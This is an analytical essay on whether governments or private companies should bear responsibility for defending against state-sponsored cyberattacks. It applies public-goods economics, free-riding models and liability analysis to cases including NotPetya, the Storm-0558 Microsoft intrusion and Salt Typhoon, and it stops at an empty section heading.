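# Who Should Defend Private Companies Against Cyberattacks by Foreign States

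## The question and the argument for public responsibility

Foreign governments hack private companies to spy on, steal from, damage or pressure them. The term "state attacker" covers intelligence officers, soldiers and groups that work under a government's direction. Many of their targets are critical infrastructure, systems such as pipelines, power and telecoms whose failure would harm the whole country. Private companies own most of this infrastructure in the United States. *Public–private partnerships in national cyber-security strategies* (Carr, 2016) puts the private share at about 85 per cent around the year 2000. *Cybersecurity and Public Goods* (Rosenzweig) cites a similar range for computer infrastructure but warns that nobody can find an authoritative source for it.

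The companies also do most of the defending. Since 2000, successive US presidents have called a "public–private partnership" the cornerstone of national cybersecurity, but Carr found that by 2016 none had specified what each partner had to do.

This arrangement differs from the one for older kinds of attack. If a foreign bomber flew toward an oil refinery, the air force would try to shoot it down, and nobody would blame the refinery's owner for having no missiles. If the same government sent hackers into the refinery's network, the owner's security staff would have to stop them, and customers and legislators might well blame the owner if they got through. *Clear Thinking About Protecting the Nation in the Cyber Domain* (Alexander, Jaffer and Brunet, 2017) makes the same point about the retail chain Target. Americans do not expect Target to keep surface-to-air missiles against Russian planes,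 but they do expect it to defend itself online against any attacker. Alexander had run both the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command. By 2017 all three worked for IronNet, a cybersecurity company, so they had a commercial stake in the subject.

The contrast is only partial. During the conflict with Iran in 2026, the Trump administration urged energy companies to strengthen both their physical security and their cybersecurity in case of retaliation, according to *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. Companies have always paid for fences and guards. But on land the army takes over at some point, and most people could say roughly where. Companies and officials still disagree about whether there is such a point on computer networks.

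### What state attackers want

In January 2010, Google disclosed an intrusion from China that seemed to be aimed at Chinese human rights activists. The intruders also took some of Google's intellectual property, so a single operation can involve both espionage and theft. Rosenzweig reports that the campaign hit at least twenty other major companies.

In 2017, intruders spent 76 days inside the network of Equifax, the American credit bureau, copying customer records. Three security specialists, writing in The Hill's *Should private companies be drafted in the cyber war?*, concluded that a state was very likely behind the theft, because the intruders stayed so long and never tried to make money from the records. A patient criminal might behave the same way, though. AI developers also have data worth stealing, since anyone who copies a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make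 up the model) can run the model.

Sabotage aims to cause damage, and it can spread beyond its target. In August 2012 an attack disabled over 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco, and American intelligence officials believed Iran was responsible, The New York Times reported in *Security Chief Says Computer Attacks Will Be Met* (2013). Russian military intelligence released the destructive program NotPetya in 2017, and an interviewee told the news site The Record that the target was probably the government of Ukraine. The program spread through Ukrainian tax software and hit the shipping line Maersk, the drug maker Merck and the courier FedEx, none of which was involved in the conflict.

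A state can also attack a company to make it, or others, change what they do, as North Korea did to Sony Pictures in 2014 over a comedy about the killing of its leader. Some intruders do nothing visible. The *ISA National Defense Cyber Threat Report* describes Chinese state hackers who have embedded themselves in American electric utilities so that they could disrupt the economy and the military later. The report comes from the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group with an interest in who pays for defence.

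The targeted companies cannot easily tell these aims apart. Rosenzweig explains that an intrusion needs a weakness, a way to reach it and a payload (the code that carries out the attacker's aim), and that the first two look the same whatever the payload does. He compares the defender to an air force that can never tell whether the plane crossing the border is an airliner, a spy plane or a bomber. Attackers can also hide who they are, and identifying them takes time and money. A rule that made companies responsible for defending against criminals and the government responsible for defending against states would therefore be hard to apply at the moment of entry, when the company must already be defending itself against both.

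### The tasks within defence

People use "defence" for at least six different tasks, and a government could take on some of them and leave the rest.

| Task | What it involves | Who mostly does it for a US company now |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing entry | Closing weaknesses before an intruder uses them | The company and its suppliers |
| Detecting entry | Noticing that someone is inside | The company and its security firms, sometimes after a government warning |
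| Removing the intruder | Finding every foothold and closing it | The company and the specialists it hires, sometimes with federal help |
| Naming the attacker (attribution) | Establishing who did it, and saying so | Security firms and intelligence agencies |
| Deterring the next attack | Making attack likely to fail, or threatening a cost in return | The government, for threats; the company, for making attack fail |
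| Bearing the loss | Paying for repairs, lost business and lawsuits | The company, its insurers and its customers |

An air force can detect, identify and shoot down a bomber in one operation, which makes the comparison with the refinery feel simple. On a computer network, different people do these tasks, often weeks apart. Prevention may also fail even when they do it well. Nick Andersen, acting director of the main US civilian cyber agency, wrote in its October 2026 strategy that there is "no guarantee that a strong defense will eliminate intrusions" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2030 Sets Out 'Aggressive, Anticipatory' Cyber Defense Strategy*, 2026). The strategy therefore emphasizes finding intruders quickly, evicting them and keeping services running in the meantime.

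### What government bodies may do for a company

That agency is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA, which Congress created in 2018 to help federal agencies, infrastructure operators and other companies secure their networks. It issues warnings and advice, and its regional staff have tested operators' security for free. McKay (2026), in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*, reports that CISA has lost roughly a third of its workforce and that in late August 2026 it dropped six types of free assessment, which it called redundant. Under the October strategy, described in MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*, CISA will concentrate on systems whose disruption would do the most harm, so a retailer like Target can probably hope for less attention than a power company can.

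The FBI investigates cyberattacks on companies. In 2019, specialists writing in The Hill likened its help to a police report after a burglary, useful for catching the thieves but too late to keep them out. The FBI has since published its first cyber strategy, which focuses on disrupting attackers.

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and advises on protecting networks. After the 2010 intrusion, Google asked the NSA to help find weaknesses in Google's systems and assess the intruders' capabilities. In return, Google was to share what it knew about the malicious code. Rosenzweig finds it telling that one of the world's most skilled technology companies asked the government for help at all, and that it passed over the Department of Homeland Security, which was formally responsible for helping.

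Cyber Command, the military's force for operations on computer networks, is not meant to guard all the country's networks as the air force guards the sky, though many people assume it is. Emerson Brooking, who worked on cyber policy at the Defense Department, told McKay that defending all US networks is "explicitly not the mission of U.S. cyber forces". Alexander and colleagues (2017) wrote that Cyber Command lacked the authority, the rules of engagement and the view into networks that it would need to defend even the federal government. Companies in the defence industrial base, which supply the military, have had somewhat more help. Members of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2012) discussed a pilot programme that the Pentagon had run with some of them and with internet providers such as AT&T and Verizon.

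In Britain, companies get advice and help with serious incidents from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. American companies seeking the same help have to choose between CISA and the NSA.

### The argument in four steps

Companies and officials have disagreed about who should defend private networks. In its 2003 cybersecurity strategy, which Carr quotes, the Bush administration said that the government could not protect the networks of private banks, energy companies and other firms, and that doing so was not its job. A witness at a congressional hearing on infrastructure gave industry's view that companies would handle low-level threats and the government should deal with organised crime, terrorists and foreign states. Carr calls this "disputed responsibility". The following argument supports industry's position, at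 least on attacks by states.

1. Defence against foreign states benefits people who do not pay for it.
2. No private firm can be expected to withstand a foreign state.
3. Only governments may use the most effective tools against a foreign state.
4. Therefore governments should supply this defence.

Step 1 is about incentives. Carr reports that infrastructure companies protect their systems as long as prevention costs them less than an outage would. A pipeline company that reasons this way counts its own lost sales but not the harm to drivers who cannot buy petrol, as happened to many on the US East Coast when criminals' ransomware led Colonial Pipeline to shut down in 2021. Economists call such an uncounted cost an externality. People who favour public provision often go further and call cyber defence a public good, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude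 those who do not pay. National defence is the textbook case. If cybersecurity works the same way, each company has a reason to wait for others to pay for it, and Rosenzweig gives the standard remedy as taxation or some other mandate. However, he doubts that all cybersecurity works that way. He treats it as a bundle in which a firewall is an ordinary private purchase and threat information is a public good.

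Step 2 is about ability, and "expected" can mean two things there. It can be a prediction that the company will lose. Alexander and colleagues predict this when they write that companies lack the capacity and the capability to stop a state. James Lewis, a long-standing adviser on cyber policy, described to McKay small water utilities with about a dozen employees, one of whom does cybersecurity in his spare time. Such a utility would be very unlikely to keep out a foreign intelligence service. But "expected" can also be a judgement that it would be unfair to blame the company when it loses. The prediction could be right even if the judgement is wrong. A House committee found in 2018 that Equifax had failed to put an adequate security programme in place, and a company can deserve blame for that even if a state would have got in anyway.

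Step 3 is about what companies are allowed to do. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 prohibits companies from entering computers that belong to someone else, as SiliconANGLE (2019) explains, so a victim that breaks into its attacker's computers breaks the law. Alexander and colleagues want to keep it that way, since a company may strike the wrong party and would probably not bear the consequences. Fear of retaliation has restrained even the government. When Iranian hackers attacked US banks in 2012, officials first wanted to hit back but held off because they doubted that the country could withstand the response, according to James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, whose account appears in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Cyber, US Must Demonstrate to Deter*. The limits on companies have loosened slightly since then. In August 2026, President Trump announced that federal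 law enforcement agencies may work with private firms on offensive strikes against foreign attackers.

Someone could accept all three premises and still reject step 4, because the argument also depends on the assumption that a government can do the job better than the company can. The record of the US agencies gives some reason to doubt this. Steve Durbin, who heads an association of corporate security departments, argues in SecurityWeek's *Government Can't Win the Cyber War Without the Private Sector* that the state cannot by itself secure what private companies build and operate. Alexander and colleagues partly agree. They want Cyber Command to have more authority, but they add that neither side can protect the networks without close cooperation. The premises also apply to different tasks. The legal ban on breaking into other people's computers is a strong reason for governments to handle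 retaliation, but it is irrelevant to who should install software updates at a refinery.

### Four senses of "responsible"

Step 4 also leaves open what a government would have to do, because a government can be "responsible" for defence in four senses. It can do the work, with its own staff watching company networks and removing intruders. It can pay for the work and let companies or contractors carry it out. It can require the work by law. Or it can be accountable to voters and legislators when a foreign state breaches a company's network.

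Writers on the subject often shift from one sense of public responsibility to another. The economist Martin Feldstein called an article "Everyone Should Pay for Cyber Defense", but in the passage that the economics site Econlib quotes, he wants infrastructure companies themselves to meet a high standard of protection. CSIS, in a passage quoted by the Mercatus Center, argued that market forces alone would never provide the security that national objectives require, and concluded that the government should regulate. Industry tends to start from a similar observation but conclude that the government should pay. Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, accepts that companies owe a commercial level of security but treats anything national security requires beyond that as separate, as Mitchell (2021) reports in *As cyber regulation advances, ISA's Clinton presses message to delineate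 government-industry responsibilities*. That division makes it natural to ask taxpayers to pay for the difference.

Governments have been most willing to leave companies with responsibility in the sense of answering for failure. After the Equifax breach, the congressional committee criticised the company, and the rating agency Moody's cut Equifax's outlook as the costs mounted. Carr worries about democracy, because if a private company answers for a lapse in national security, voters have no one to remove from office.

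The premises support different senses of public responsibility. If the problem is that companies ignore harm to others, a legal standard or a subsidy might solve it without officials touching any company's network. If the problem is that no company can withstand an attack by a state, a legal standard would help much less, because the government would be ordering companies to do what it believes they cannot. The limits on private retaliation support direct government action, but only on the attacker's side.

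## Is defence against foreign states a public good?

People who defend step 1 of the argument for public responsibility often call cybersecurity a public good, a term economists use more narrowly than most politicians do. Some of the six tasks of defence fit the economists' definition well, but others do not fit it at all, so government action on those needs a different justification.

### Four kinds of goods

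A public good is both non-rival and non-excludable, and a good can have one property without the other. A good is non-rival if one person's use of it leaves no less for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives a symphony as an example and contrasts it with rice, which is rival because nobody can eat a grain that someone else has eaten. A good is non-excludable if people cannot be kept from using it. A field is excludable because its owner can fence it off, but a streetlight is not, because whoever pays for it cannot stop the neighbours from using its light.

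| | Supplier can keep non-payers out | Supplier cannot keep non-payers out |
|---|---|---|
| **One person's use leaves less for others** | Private good: shoes, a firewall | Common-pool good: a fishing ground |
| **One person's use leaves no less for others** | Club good: a cinema, a secure network | Public good: national defence, threat information |

The cybersecurity entries are Rosenzweig's, and the one for threat information turns out to need a correction.

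A good's place in the table does not depend on who supplies it. If a city gave away shoes, they would still be private goods. South Korea's internet security agency set up a "Cyber Emergency Shelter", a bank of well-defended servers for small businesses. Qualifying businesses could have their incoming traffic screened there for free, and could move in when an attack flooded their own sites. Rosenzweig likens the shelter to policing and thinks it fits the idea of defence as a public good, as long as it has room for everyone. But the shelter had limited capacity and admitted only businesses that registered, so by the two tests it was closer to a private good that the government gave away.

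### Sorting the tasks

| Task | Does one user leave less for others? | Can a supplier keep non-payers out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing entry | Yes | Yes | Private |
| Detecting entry | Staff time, yes; information, no | Yes | Private for monitoring, club for threat information |
| Removing the intruder | Yes | Yes | Private |
| Naming the attacker | No | Only until someone publishes the name | Club, then public |
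| Deterring by threat | No | Hardly | Close to a pure public good |
| Bearing the loss | Yes | Yes | Private |

Most of the daily work of cyber defence is a private good. An engineer fixing vulnerabilities in a refinery's network cannot work for a bank at the same time, and the refinery can keep the engineer to itself. The same is true of guards and of the specialists who remove intruders. Software is a partial exception because a vendor can write a security update once and give it to everybody at almost no extra cost, but installing it on each company's machines is still private work. Rosenzweig cites evidence from the financial sector that the market supplies this kind of security adequately.

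Information about threats is different. If an analyst works out which internet addresses a Chinese hacking group is using, a thousand companies can block them as easily as one. Rosenzweig classes threat information as a public good for this reason. *Cybersecurity*, a 2018 article in The National Interest, takes the same view. Its full headline calls cybersecurity as a whole a public good, but the article concedes that security for a particular firm is private.

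A supplier of threat information can withhold it from those who don't pay. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) sends warnings about hackers to American state and local governments. Federal money kept membership free for more than 20 years, until the Department of Homeland Security cancelled the funding in 2025 and the centre began to charge. It had 18,574 members on the day the funding ended and 5,618 by mid-June 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). Those who left lost access to its threat data. This kind of threat information is therefore a club good, which looked like a public good only because the government was paying for it.

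The centre had a reason to charge, because tailored intelligence and round-the-clock monitoring need staff and equipment, according to the *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* from the Center for Internet Security, the non-profit that runs it. Monitoring one county's network takes staff time away from other counties, but sending one more county an existing warning costs almost nothing, so a fee that shuts that county out is wasteful. Econlib's *Public Goods* makes the same point about an outdoor show in a large field, where extra spectators cost nothing and spoil nobody's view. The waste is a reason for the government to pay for wider distribution of threat information, but it does not show that officials have to produce the information, which security companies already sell.

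In one sense, threat information is partly rival. Rosenzweig notes that disclosing it can compromise the sources the government used to collect it. An attacker who reads a warning can also change network addresses, so a widely shared warning may soon become less useful to each recipient.

Deterrence by threat of retaliation comes closest to a textbook public good. If fear of American retaliation stops Iran from attacking American banks, every bank benefits, including one that lobbied against the taxes that paid for the deterrent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people have to consume whatever level of a public good exists, so a bank that would prefer a less confrontational policy cannot opt out of this one. A government could narrow the protection by announcing that it will retaliate only for attacks on critical infrastructure. Deterrence would then be a public good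 for power companies but might do little for a retailer.

Knowledge of who carried out an attack can be a club good or a public good. It is a club good when a security firm sells its conclusion to only a few clients. Once anyone publishes the attacker's name, every company can use it, and so can the diplomats and prosecutors who need it before they can threaten anyone.

### Free riding

Companies wait for others to pay for a public good because each does better by waiting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two people, Bob and Sally, who would each pay up to 100 for a radio station that costs 150 to set up. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. If Sally pays alone, she loses 50 and Bob gains 100. Bob does better by refusing whether or not Sally pays, and the same is true of Sally. So neither pays, and they go without a station that both wanted. Bob is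 trying to be a free rider, someone who benefits without paying. Rosenzweig adds a second obstacle, the assurance problem, in which people would pay but expect too few others to join in.

Real people are somewhat more cooperative than Bob and Sally. In experiments where subjects can put money into a shared pot, total contributions typically reach 40 to 60 per cent of the amount that would be best for the group. They fall as the game goes on and rise when people can talk face to face. Companies also share some threat information voluntarily. Cisco, Microsoft, Intel and IBM helped to found a consortium to do this, and Rosenzweig thinks it may work better than its federal counterpart.

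The US government runs a free exchange called Automated Indicator Sharing, which passes technical signs of attack between agencies and companies. In 2024 a single private partner supplied 89 per cent of the exchange's public collection and 83 per cent of its federal one, according to the Department of Homeland Security inspector general's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). This is roughly what free riding would look like, with most members relying on information that one member supplies.

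The membership figures fit free riding less well. The number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024, and a free rider has no reason to leave an exchange that costs nothing. Organisations that leave have probably decided that the information is not worth the trouble of connecting. The inspector general blames CISA, which runs the exchange, for doing too little to recruit members. The reviewers asked 135 participants for their views, but only ten gave them. Those ten found the exchange useful.

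Companies also have reasons to keep quiet that have little to do with free riding. A company that reports a breach may lose customers and face lawsuits, and its managers may lose their jobs. Rosenzweig suggests a non-profit corporation, chartered by Congress, to collect and distribute threat information so that companies could contribute without exposing themselves to competitors. He admits the corporation would be an attractive target for hackers. US information-sharing law tries to reduce the fear of lawsuits more directly.

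Some shared goods get paid for because the supplier ties them to something it can sell. British lighthouses were hard to charge for because any passing ship could see the light, so the authorities collected the money when ships came into port. The private partner that dominates the federal exchange works in a similar way. It is a cybersecurity platform that passes on what its own customers contribute.

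### Public goods and externalities

The refinery's firewall is a private good, but a successful attack on the refinery could still harm people who have never done business with it. That harm is an externality. Externalities are easy to confuse with public goods because every public good creates them, but private goods can create them too. Honey is a private good, for example, but a honey farm's bees also pollinate the orchard next door, which is a beneficial externality.

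The government may have to supply or fund a good that nobody can charge for, but it only has to change what a company pays when the problem is that the company ignores the harm to others.

Suppose a security control costs $15m and would cut a company's chance of a serious breach from 20 per cent to 10 per cent. A breach would cost the company $100m and society as a whole, including the company, $1bn. The control would save the company 10 per cent of $100m, or $10m on average, so the company sensibly declines to buy it. But it would save society 10 per cent of $1bn, or $100m on average, so the company's decision leaves society $85m worse off on average.

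Several remedies would change the company's decision. In this table, the company's expected cost is the average cost of breaches and penalties, plus the price of the control if the company installs it.

| Arrangement | Expected cost without the control | Expected cost with the control | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | $20m | $25m | Declines |
| Legal requirement, with an expected penalty of $10m for ignoring it | $30m | $25m | Installs |
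| Subsidy of $6m | $20m | $19m | Installs |
| Liability for everyone's losses | $200m | $115m | Installs |
| The same liability, but only for companies that skipped the control | $200m | $25m | Installs |

These remedies differ mainly in who pays, and none of them puts officials on the company's network. The legal requirement leaves the company $5m worse off, while the subsidy passes some of the cost to taxpayers. Under strict liability, a company is liable for everyone's losses, so even one that installed the control faces an average of $100m in breach costs. A negligence rule avoids this by holding companies liable only if they took too little care.

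Strict liability also fails if the company cannot pay. A company with only $140m to lose goes bankrupt whether a breach costs $140m or $1bn. The control therefore saves it only 10 per cent of $140m, or $14m, so the company will still decline it.

Each remedy also requires somebody to estimate the $1bn. Rosenzweig describes a consultancy's estimate that cyber intrusions cost Britain £27 billion a year, a figure one critic called "nonsense", and he doubts that anyone can fairly estimate the damage to national security. He also worries that regulators work so slowly that a rule requiring a particular control may be obsolete by the time it takes effect. He sees some merit in rules that set the outcome a company must achieve and let it choose the method.

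The example assumes that the control works. If the attacker is a foreign state that will find another way in, the control might cut the chance of a breach only from 20 per cent to 19 per cent. Society would then gain $10m from a control that costs $15m, so forcing the company to buy it would waste $5m. The case for rules and subsidies therefore depends on how much a company can do against a state, which is the subject of step 2.

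A company's security measures can have both positive and negative externalities. Rosenzweig points out that almost any security measure makes attacks more expensive and so helps everyone a little. A firewall can also send the attacker to a company with a weaker one. This is probably a larger problem with criminals, who will take anyone's money, than with a state that wants one company's secrets. But a state that wants to shut down an American pipeline, and doesn't care which, will look for the worst-defended one.

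### Weakest links and best shots

Many systems depend on several organisations at once, and the amount of free riding then depends on how their efforts combine. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, builds on earlier work by Jack Hirshleifer to analyse three cases, which it illustrates with a city wall. In the "total effort" case, the city's safety depends on the total work that everyone puts into the wall. In the "weakest link" case, it depends on the wall's lowest point, because attackers will come over there. In the "best shot" case, there are several walls and only the highest matters.

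In Varian's model, each firm chooses an effort *x*, which costs it *c* per unit, and gains *v* if the system works. The probability *P* that the system works rises with the combined effort *F*, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. A firm's expected payoff is:

*P*(*F*) × *v* − *c* × *x*

The three cases differ only in *F*, which is the sum, the smallest or the largest of the firms' efforts. A firm acting for itself adds effort until one more unit raises its own expected gain by *c*. A group would keep adding effort until one more unit raised the firms' combined expected gain by *c*.

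To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that ten identical firms each gain $10m if the system works and pay $1m per unit of effort, and that *P* = 1 − e^(−*F*).

- **Total effort.** The firms stop at about 2.3 units between them, because the next unit would be worth less than $1m to any one of them. The system works 90 per cent of the time. The group would do best at about 4.6 units and 99 per cent. The firms have given up $9m of expected benefit to save $2.3m.
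- **Best shot.** The result is the same, except that a single firm has to do all the work while the other nine wait for it.
- **Weakest link.** Each firm can match the others at 2.3 units, for 90 per cent reliability, and this is also the best outcome for the group. Nobody can free ride, because a firm that does less drags the whole system down, itself included.

The experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* support this ordering. When subjects took turns to contribute, free riding was greatest in the best-shot case and least in the weakest-link case, as predicted.

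The weakest-link case has a different problem when the firms are not identical. Suppose one of the ten gains only $2m if the system works. It will stop at about 0.7 units, and the other nine have no reason to do more because their extra effort would achieve nothing. Reliability falls to 50 per cent, although the group would do best at about 89 per cent. The small water utility whose only security specialist works in his spare time could be a firm like this.

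Liability does not fix the weakest-link case as easily as it fixed the $15m control. Varian shows that if one firm must compensate another for every failure, the compensated firm has no reason to take care. That does no harm in the total-effort case, where one firm can do all the work, but it ruins a system that depends on every firm. A legal standard of care solves the problem because each firm pays only if it falls short. Larger firms or the taxpayer could also pay to bring the smallest firm up to the standard.

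All three patterns occur in defence against states, in different tasks. Keeping a state out of connected networks is mostly a weakest-link problem, since the attacker needs only one way in. NotPetya reached companies around the world through one piece of Ukrainian tax software. Threat information and attribution are mostly best-shot problems, because once one capable team has identified the group behind an intrusion, a second team adds little except confirmation. The general level of security best fits the total-effort pattern, because every protected computer makes attacks a little harder. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) lists the control of computer viruses among its examples of "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods, alongside dike building and disease control.

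Best-shot goods are the most natural for a government to supply, because only one supplier is needed and everyone else has a strong reason to wait for someone else to act. Intelligence agencies are obvious candidates to supply them. In a weakest-link problem, the government's natural role is to set a standard and help those who cannot meet it, because its skill at defending networks does not protect the networks it does not defend.

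Varian also sketches a version in which someone is trying to break the system. The chance of failure then depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's, and the result depends on which side has the lower ratio of costs to stakes. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep the attacker away. If the attacker's is lower, the defender has to spend as much as it can and the attacker still keeps trying. A company that counts only its own losses is likely to have the higher ratio when a state badly wants something from it. Liability for all of society's losses would raise the stakes of the company in the earlier example from $100m to $1bn and divide its ratio by ten, which might or might not bring it below the state's. Deterrence raises the attacker's ratio by increasing its costs.

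### A film studio and a pipeline

Sony Pictures differs from Colonial Pipeline in these respects. A breach at a film studio mainly hurts the studio, its staff and its business partners. If a breach would cost the studio $100m and society as a whole $120m, the same $15m control would save society only $12m on average, and the studio would be right to refuse it. A rule or subsidy that led the studio to buy the control would leave society worse off on average.

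One could object that North Korea attacked Sony to suppress a film, and that a country loses more than a studio's profits when foreign governments can do that. I think this is the best argument for treating the attack as a public matter, since everyone benefits from living where studios need not fear foreign governments, even people who never watch the films. But it is an argument for deterrence rather than for protecting Sony's network, because a better firewall at Sony would do little for the next studio. Deterrence would also protect more than studios. The National Interest reported that US prosecutors charged Park Jin Hyok with hacking Sony for North Korea and also accused him of helping to steal $81m from a Bangladeshi bank, so anything that stopped his group would have protected both.

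A pipeline looks much more like the original example, because an attack on it causes losses to others many times larger than the owner's. Petrol is still a private good, and so is the firewall that protects its delivery. The government can therefore use a rule, a subsidy or liability to deal with the harm to drivers while the owner keeps defending its own network. An AI developer whose stolen model weights would strengthen a hostile military may be more like the pipeline than the studio.

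Dividing defences into public and private goods is seriously difficult because an army is also made of private goods. A soldier guarding one bridge cannot guard another, and an anti-aircraft battery beside a refinery protects the refinery first. Economists still call national defence a public good because it makes the country safe for everyone in it. A pipeline's firewall could also be called a public good for that reason if the army needs the fuel. Rosenzweig notes that the government's command and communications depend on private networks.

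I think security does contribute to a public good for a small number of systems, but that doesn't mean the government should do the work. The owner gets part of the benefit and already has staff on the network, and the government can pay or order it to do more. The army took over air defence partly because no refinery could run an air force, but every refinery has to run its own computers.

Even if a good is public, the state may be unable to supply it. In *Private Sector Cyberweapons*, the Oxford scholar Lucas Kello describes a "sovereignty gap", in which companies can no longer count on the government to protect them against every serious threat. Kello thinks governments are even less able to protect companies from states such as China and Russia than from criminals, although people most expect a government to protect them from other states.

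The first premise therefore covers deterrence almost completely, and it covers attribution once the findings are public. It supports public funding for sharing threat information, which private firms can produce but will distribute too narrowly. It also supports rules or subsidies for preventing, detecting and removing intruders where a breach would greatly harm outsiders, as at a pipeline. It gives the government little reason to do or pay for that work at a film studio, where the case would have to rest on the studio's inability to defend itself.

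## Can a private company be expected to withstand a foreign state?

The right rule or subsidy can give a pipeline company a reason to defend its network, but that achieves little if a foreign state will get in anyway. Step 2 of the argument for public responsibility is that no private firm can be expected to withstand such an attacker, which is partly a prediction and partly a judgement about blame. Coley (2020), in *The Public Sector’s Responsibility to the Private Sector*, does not separate the two when he writes that companies are not entirely equipped to secure themselves "and they should not have to be". The breaches he lists just before this include card thefts at the department stores Saks and Lord & Taylor, which he does not link to any state, and the theft of records from a federal agency. These cases show that all sorts of organisations lose data, but not that a well-run company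 would have lost to a state, or that it would be wrong to blame one that did.

### What a state can bring to an attack

Harel (2022) observes in *Nation-state cyberattacks threaten the private sector* that criminals may abandon a target once the effort outweighs the likely profit, while a state can concentrate on one target regardless of the financial return. Harel works for a security company, but few people in the field would disagree with this point.

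States are also patient. A Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 has been active since about 2000, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major incidents for the US government. Microsoft believes that the group took over the computer of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a company that Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft then gave the engineer a login to its own network, and the group used the engineer's access to get in.

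A state can recruit or plant employees too. When Microsoft investigated how Storm-0558 had stolen one of its secret keys, one of its 46 hypotheses was that an insider took the key while Microsoft was creating it. A state's hackers can also save "zero-days", flaws the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed, for the targets they want most.

Finally, a state can reach a company through its suppliers. In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a back door in an update to Orion, a network-monitoring program made by the American company SolarWinds. Customers who followed standard security advice and installed the update promptly gave the attackers a way into their networks.

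The attacker also needs to succeed only once. If each attempt on a company has a 1 per cent chance of working and a state makes 200 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent. If the company improves its defences until each attempt has only a 0.1 per cent chance, the figure falls to 18 per cent, but a state can raise it to about its earlier level by making 2,000 attempts. Larry Clinton makes the same point about resources in the Internet Security Alliance's *What the Venezuelan Operation Illustrates About U.S. Cybersecurity* (2026): "Compared to China, every company is a small company."

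### The complaint about compliance rules

The Internet Security Alliance says that US policy expects companies to defend themselves against states by complying with a confusing mix of old and unproven rules, although no company can hold out indefinitely, however well it does the basics. Its president, Larry Clinton, cites studies in which duplicated requirements take up between 40 and 78 per cent of cybersecurity resources, depending on the sector. He estimates that industry could save up to $50bn a year, but the Alliance produced that number with AI tools and Clinton does not insist on its precision. He also thinks regulators are too slow, and in *Opening Statement ISA President Larry Clinton World Economic Forum Cybersecurity Debate* (Clinton, 2026) he estimates that rules enacted this year would not take full effect until 2030.

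Most of this is a complaint about badly made rules, which would waste just as much money if every attacker were a criminal rather than a foreign state. Clinton wants to remove duplicate regulations and keep the core ones, and the Internet Security Alliance accepts in another report that cybersecurity requirements are necessary. Industry and its critics therefore agree that there should be a minimum standard, but disagree about how high it should be and whether a company that fell below it can be excused because its attacker was a foreign state.

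### Two intrusions through avoidable weaknesses

In May 2023, Storm-0558 began reading mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. When someone logs in, the service issues a token, a digital pass that the user's browser sends with each later request. Microsoft signs these tokens with a secret key so that its computers can recognise them. Storm-0558 had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016, and used it to forge tokens for other people's mailboxes. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made it work for organisations' accounts too. The group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations, including the mailboxes of the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

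The FBI and CISA judged the attacker highly sophisticated, but the Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but that year it stopped replacing such keys by hand after a major outage linked to the practice. It had no system to alert staff that an old key was still valid. Other cloud companies had rebuilt their login systems after a Chinese campaign hit Google in 2009. Google now records most of the tokens it issues so that it can reject forgeries. Amazon's system derives keys that each authorise only a specific action.

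Microsoft never found out how the group stole the key, so the Board could not show that ordinary care would have prevented the theft. It did show that the key, which was seven years old, should no longer have worked. If Microsoft had retired keys on its own schedule, even a spy inside the company would have gained little by stealing it.

In a second example, the campaign known as Salt Typhoon, Chinese hackers got into at least nine American telecom companies, including AT&T and Verizon, and into the systems that carriers use to carry out wiretaps for the police. In August 2025 agencies from the US and twelve other countries published an advisory, NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), on intrusions that partly overlap with this campaign. It reported that the hackers were having "considerable success" with publicly known flaws and "other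 avoidable weaknesses", and that nobody had yet seen them use a zero-day. One of the flaws it lists dates from 2018. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees telecoms, said in the committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack* (2025) that carriers had left some patches unapplied for seven years. Senators Wyden and Warner wrote that some carriers had reused passwords across equipment and had not required a second proof of identity from their most powerful administrators, a gap similar to the one through which criminals entered Colonial Pipeline.

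The Internet Security Alliance wrote of the Salt Typhoon campaign that no private company or group of companies can fend off a power like China. The campaign is poor evidence for that claim because the carriers had left known flaws unfixed, though China may well be able to defeat a carrier that does everything right.

Both cases are limited as evidence. The NSA and its partners call the hackers' first point of entry a critical gap in what investigators know, so the hackers may have used zero-days that nobody detected. Investigators also catch clumsy intruders more often than skilful ones, so official reports probably exaggerate how often states rely on ordinary weaknesses. But the cases show that proving a state was behind an attack does not prove that the company's precautions were adequate or that better ones would have been pointless.

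### Stopping an attack and surviving one

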